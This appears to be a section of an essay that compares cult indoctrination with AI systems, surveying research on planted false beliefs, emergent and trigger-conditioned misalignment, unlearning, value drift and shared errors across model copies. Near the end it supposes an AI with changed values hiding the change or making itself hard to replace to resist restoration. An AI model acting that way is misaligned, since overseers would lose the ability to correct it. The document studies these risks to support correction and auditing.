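If a false belief exists only in a language model's context, developers can delete the text that supports it rather than wait for the model to revise the belief. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested this on agents that arranged meetings through shared message boards. Hostile agents had claimed that one participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had believed this, the researchers deleted some of the messages and asked the agent again.

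| What the researchers deleted | False answers afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 |
| The one message that seemed most necessary to the belief | 50 |
| Messages picked at random, as many as in the last row | 41 |
| The set of messages that their method identified as support | 2 |

The last deletion also raised the share of correct answers from 18 to 80 percent. Removing one message did little because others repeated the claim. Similarly, a cult member who learns that one testimony was false can fall back on the rest, but nobody can remove all of them from the member's memory at once.

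A falsehood is harder to delete once it has spread beyond the conversation. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents had private memories and could search a shared web. In the worst case they accepted 96 percent of the invented claims, and false beliefs could persist after the agent that invented the claims had stopped posting. At best, countermeasures lowered the share of false beliefs from 84.4 percent to 27.8 percent. Specific refutations worked better than general advice to be careful, but no countermeasure removed the beliefs completely.

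The cult analogy overstates the risk for a language model whose operator keeps full records and knows that something is wrong. An operator who deletes the chat but leaves the agent's notes and the web pages has much less advantage over a cult member's worried parent.

### Training a bad character away

Influence that has reached a model's weights requires more training to correct. Argument alone often fails. The beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted in models usually survived four rounds of debate.

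The best evidence on changed character comes from "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. A model that has learned to write insecure code without warning its users may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the change is easy to reverse. Training a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, and training it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 percent. In a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal by the end of a longer run.

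The reversal may be easy because the bad training only strengthened a character the model already had, and a little good training weakens it again. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for internal features that the bad training had strengthened. Turning up single features made as many as 62 percent of a normal model's answers misaligned, and turning them down brought misaligned models close to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

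Some of the speed of correction is doubtful. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to correct the model, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared and the corrected model could become misaligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects that such evidence lacks an intervention with a matched control. It also reports that penalties which discourage the bad character fail by the second pass through the data, because the model learns another way to produce it. Blocking the internal pattern outright still worked through a second pass.

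A repaired model can also pass its tests and still have the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained models that had learned from insecure code, using up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. GPT-4o then answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly. When the prompt asked for answers laid out like computer code, as in the original training, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41 percent. Far more misalignment stayed hidden when good and bad examples were mixed from the start. When one fifth of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave fewer than 0.4 percent misaligned answers to the plain questions and 22.3 percent to the code-like ones.

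A language model that seems corrected until it meets a particular trigger would be like a former cult member who seems fully recovered until somebody starts an old hymn. Even so, no exit counsellor has a remedy as quick as retraining a model on 120 examples with an hour of computing. The analogy overstates how permanent a change of character would be in a language model, assuming its developers know which triggers to test.

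### Facts that outlast their correction

Planted beliefs do not always fade without correction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes an elastic pull in fine-tuned models back towards their earlier state, but Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found no such recovery when they taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France. After further training on text that left out the countries concerned, the number of prompts that drew a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The new text contained nothing to correct the falsehoods, just as a member who leaves a group and never hears its doctrine discussed again encounters nothing to correct it.

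Training on the true capitals appeared to correct models that had learned false ones, as they now preferred the right answer in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu then tested them with a game in which the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight cards. The corrected models' answers led to the right card 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The figure was 88.4 percent for models that had received the same correction without ever learning the false capitals.

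The corrected models' answers had become close to random and led to Berlin, the false capital, on only 25 of 825 boards, so they showed no hidden bias toward it. The damage was much smaller when the false statements appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, though only one model allowed a clean comparison. Still, a developer who asked these models for the capital of France would have gotten the right answer and concluded that the correction had worked.

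A second experiment used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 that claimed more than 180 arrests for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. Of 36 accounts of the fires generated by models trained on the posts, 15 included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of those 15 included the figure 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed more than half of the false accounts. Similarly, Galanter's former Unification Church members had left the organisation but kept much of its outlook.

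Developers sometimes try to delete knowledge from a model, which they call unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used one such method on a model that scored 78.9 percent on the material they wanted to remove. The score fell to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the settings, but one brief round of training on the same material brought it back to about 77 percent. Retraining a model on the text it is supposed to forget is a severe test, but training on unrelated text also reversed some of the drop, more slowly. Xu and colleagues found only one case that looked like permanent removal without damage to other knowledge.

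Developers have less of an advantage over a cult's critics when correcting false beliefs than when changing character. They can nearly always change what a model says about a fact, but they cannot assume that everything that depends on the fact has changed too.

### Restoring a system that keeps learning

The surest correction is to go back to a copy from before the trouble began. Developers who keep old versions of a language model can do this and lose only the later training. But *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) finds that a trait can have no visible effect on a saved model and still emerge when training resumes, because the training software's running records carry it. Restoring the model without clearing those records might bring the trait back.

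Old copies of a model are also useful for comparison, whereas a cult member's parents have only their memory of what their child used to be like. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activity before and after training, and the difference reveals planted facts such as the false temperature for baking cakes. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened these traces, but it also weakened the false beliefs.

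A brain-like AGI would make all this harder, because it would keep learning while it worked. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any one step. Suppose an AGI's answers on a question of value shift by 0.1 percentage points a day, and its developers can detect only changes of at least 5 points. If they compare each day's version only with the previous day's, they will never notice the shift. Comparing it with the version from 100 days earlier would reveal a 10-point shift, but by then the AGI would also have learned a great deal about solar cells, and some of the shift may be a legitimate response to what it learned.

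Restoring the older version would lose what the AGI learned in those 100 days. The developers could keep the laboratory records and let the restored AGI study them, which would recover much of the chemistry but take more computing. They could also try to transfer only the correction to the current version. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a technique called grafting, in which researchers train a change into an early version of a language model and add it to a later one. Grafted models were 30 to 46 percentage points less likely to believe in made-up organisations than models that had received the same training directly. Nobody has a brain-like AGI to test this on, but if something similar worked, its developers might be able to restore its old values and keep its knowledge.

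A restored AGI has a further weakness because it would remember nothing of what happened, whereas a former cult member like Hassan can warn others about what the group did to him. If developers exposed the AGI to the same sources again, it would probably learn the same things, with no more suspicion than before. To prevent this, they would have to remove those sources or tell the AGI what had happened to its predecessor.

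An AGI whose values had changed might also object to having its old ones restored. It would have reason to prevent this by hiding the change or making itself hard to replace. The cult analogy overstates the danger if developers notice the change early and still control the machine, but understates it if the drift is slow and the AGI's work is too valuable to interrupt, because the change becomes harder to reverse over time.

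### One error in every copy

The Unification Church needed about 1,000 workshop guests to gain 40 lasting members, but someone who has captured one AI system can make more by copying its file. The copies would also lack the variety of a human membership.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how little variety there is. They had copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and calculated how strongly the copies' mistakes went together. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

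N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so extra copies soon add nothing. The row for people in the table is an invented figure for comparison.

| Who is forecasting | Correlation of errors | Ten are worth | Any number are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| People with varied backgrounds | 0.10 | 5.3 | 10 |

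Ten copies betting together were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy alone. This was partly because of training on people's preferences, which raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models. The training that makes a model pleasant to use may therefore also make its copies more alike.

Models from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they have never communicated.

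Errors can also pass from a model to its successors, because developers often train new models on the output of old ones. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a tendency to bring up owls through ten generations of models, each trained on numbers that its predecessor had written. The tendency appeared in 56 percent of answers in the first generation and 21 percent in the tenth, while the original model almost never showed it. A person reading the numbers could not have noticed it. By contrast, most children of the Unification Church's first cohort left, although their parents had taught them the doctrine openly.

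Copies make a capture much easier to investigate. Suppose a developer suspects the group that sells the migraine remedy. Five copies of an AGI read only about the group's four successes, and five others read the results of all ten trials. The first five give the doctrine a probability of 90 percent, and the others give it 13 percent. Since the copies started out identical, the evidence must have caused the difference. Barker could not make this comparison with a person such as Steven Hassan, who had no identical copy to keep away from the workshop. The method works only if the developer has evidence from outside the group's filter, and it cannot reveal an error that the AGI already had before the copies diverged.

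The cult analogy understates the scale of the harm if copies of an AI system share an error that nobody is looking for. But corrections are just as easy to copy. Once developers have found the error and repaired one copy, they can replace the rest, whereas cult members have to be persuaded one at a time.

### Who supplies the upbringing

Unlike a cult, a developer may be the only teacher that a system has ever had.

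DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a partial example. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that the company trained its R1 model under constraints set by the state. In the official app, separate filters also interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics. *R1dacted* (2025) tested an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, on 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1. V3 refused 0.5 percent of them and responded to another 13 percent with stock statements favourable to China that did not answer the question. The researchers had chosen the prompts for their effect on R1, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that other companies can build products on DeepSeek's models and pass the restrictions on to users who don't know about them.

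DeepSeek had published R1's weights, though, and outsiders used them to retrain it on factual answers to the questions it had avoided. It then refused less often and kept its ability to reason. The doctrine was only part of R1's training, which also included a vast amount of other text, and its developer could not stop others from correcting it. If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders cannot even tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter.

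Early teaching may matter more than later teaching. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, took two models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had trained to behave less selfishly. One had first read documents setting out the principles behind the behaviour, and the other had only seen examples of it. Both then received further training on harmless, unrelated material. At its worst point, the model without the documents had lost 88 percent of the improvement, and the other had lost 39 percent. Each figure comes from a single run. If the result holds, a developer can make values more resistant to later training by teaching the principles first, whether those values are good or bad.

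A developer could have complete power over a brain-like AGI. Unlike a child born into a cult, the system might have no reason to leave and no idea that leaving was possible. The cult analogy badly understates this case, which assumes that the developer intends to deceive and that nobody else can check the developer.

The same power could make an AGI much harder to capture than any person. Its developers could raise it on rival accounts of every disputed question, show it how groups select evidence, and let it practise on thousands of false doctrines before it met a real one. No parent has time to do this much for a child. To check whether the developers had done this honestly, an outside auditor would need a copy of the weights and permission to experiment on it, as R1's critics had.
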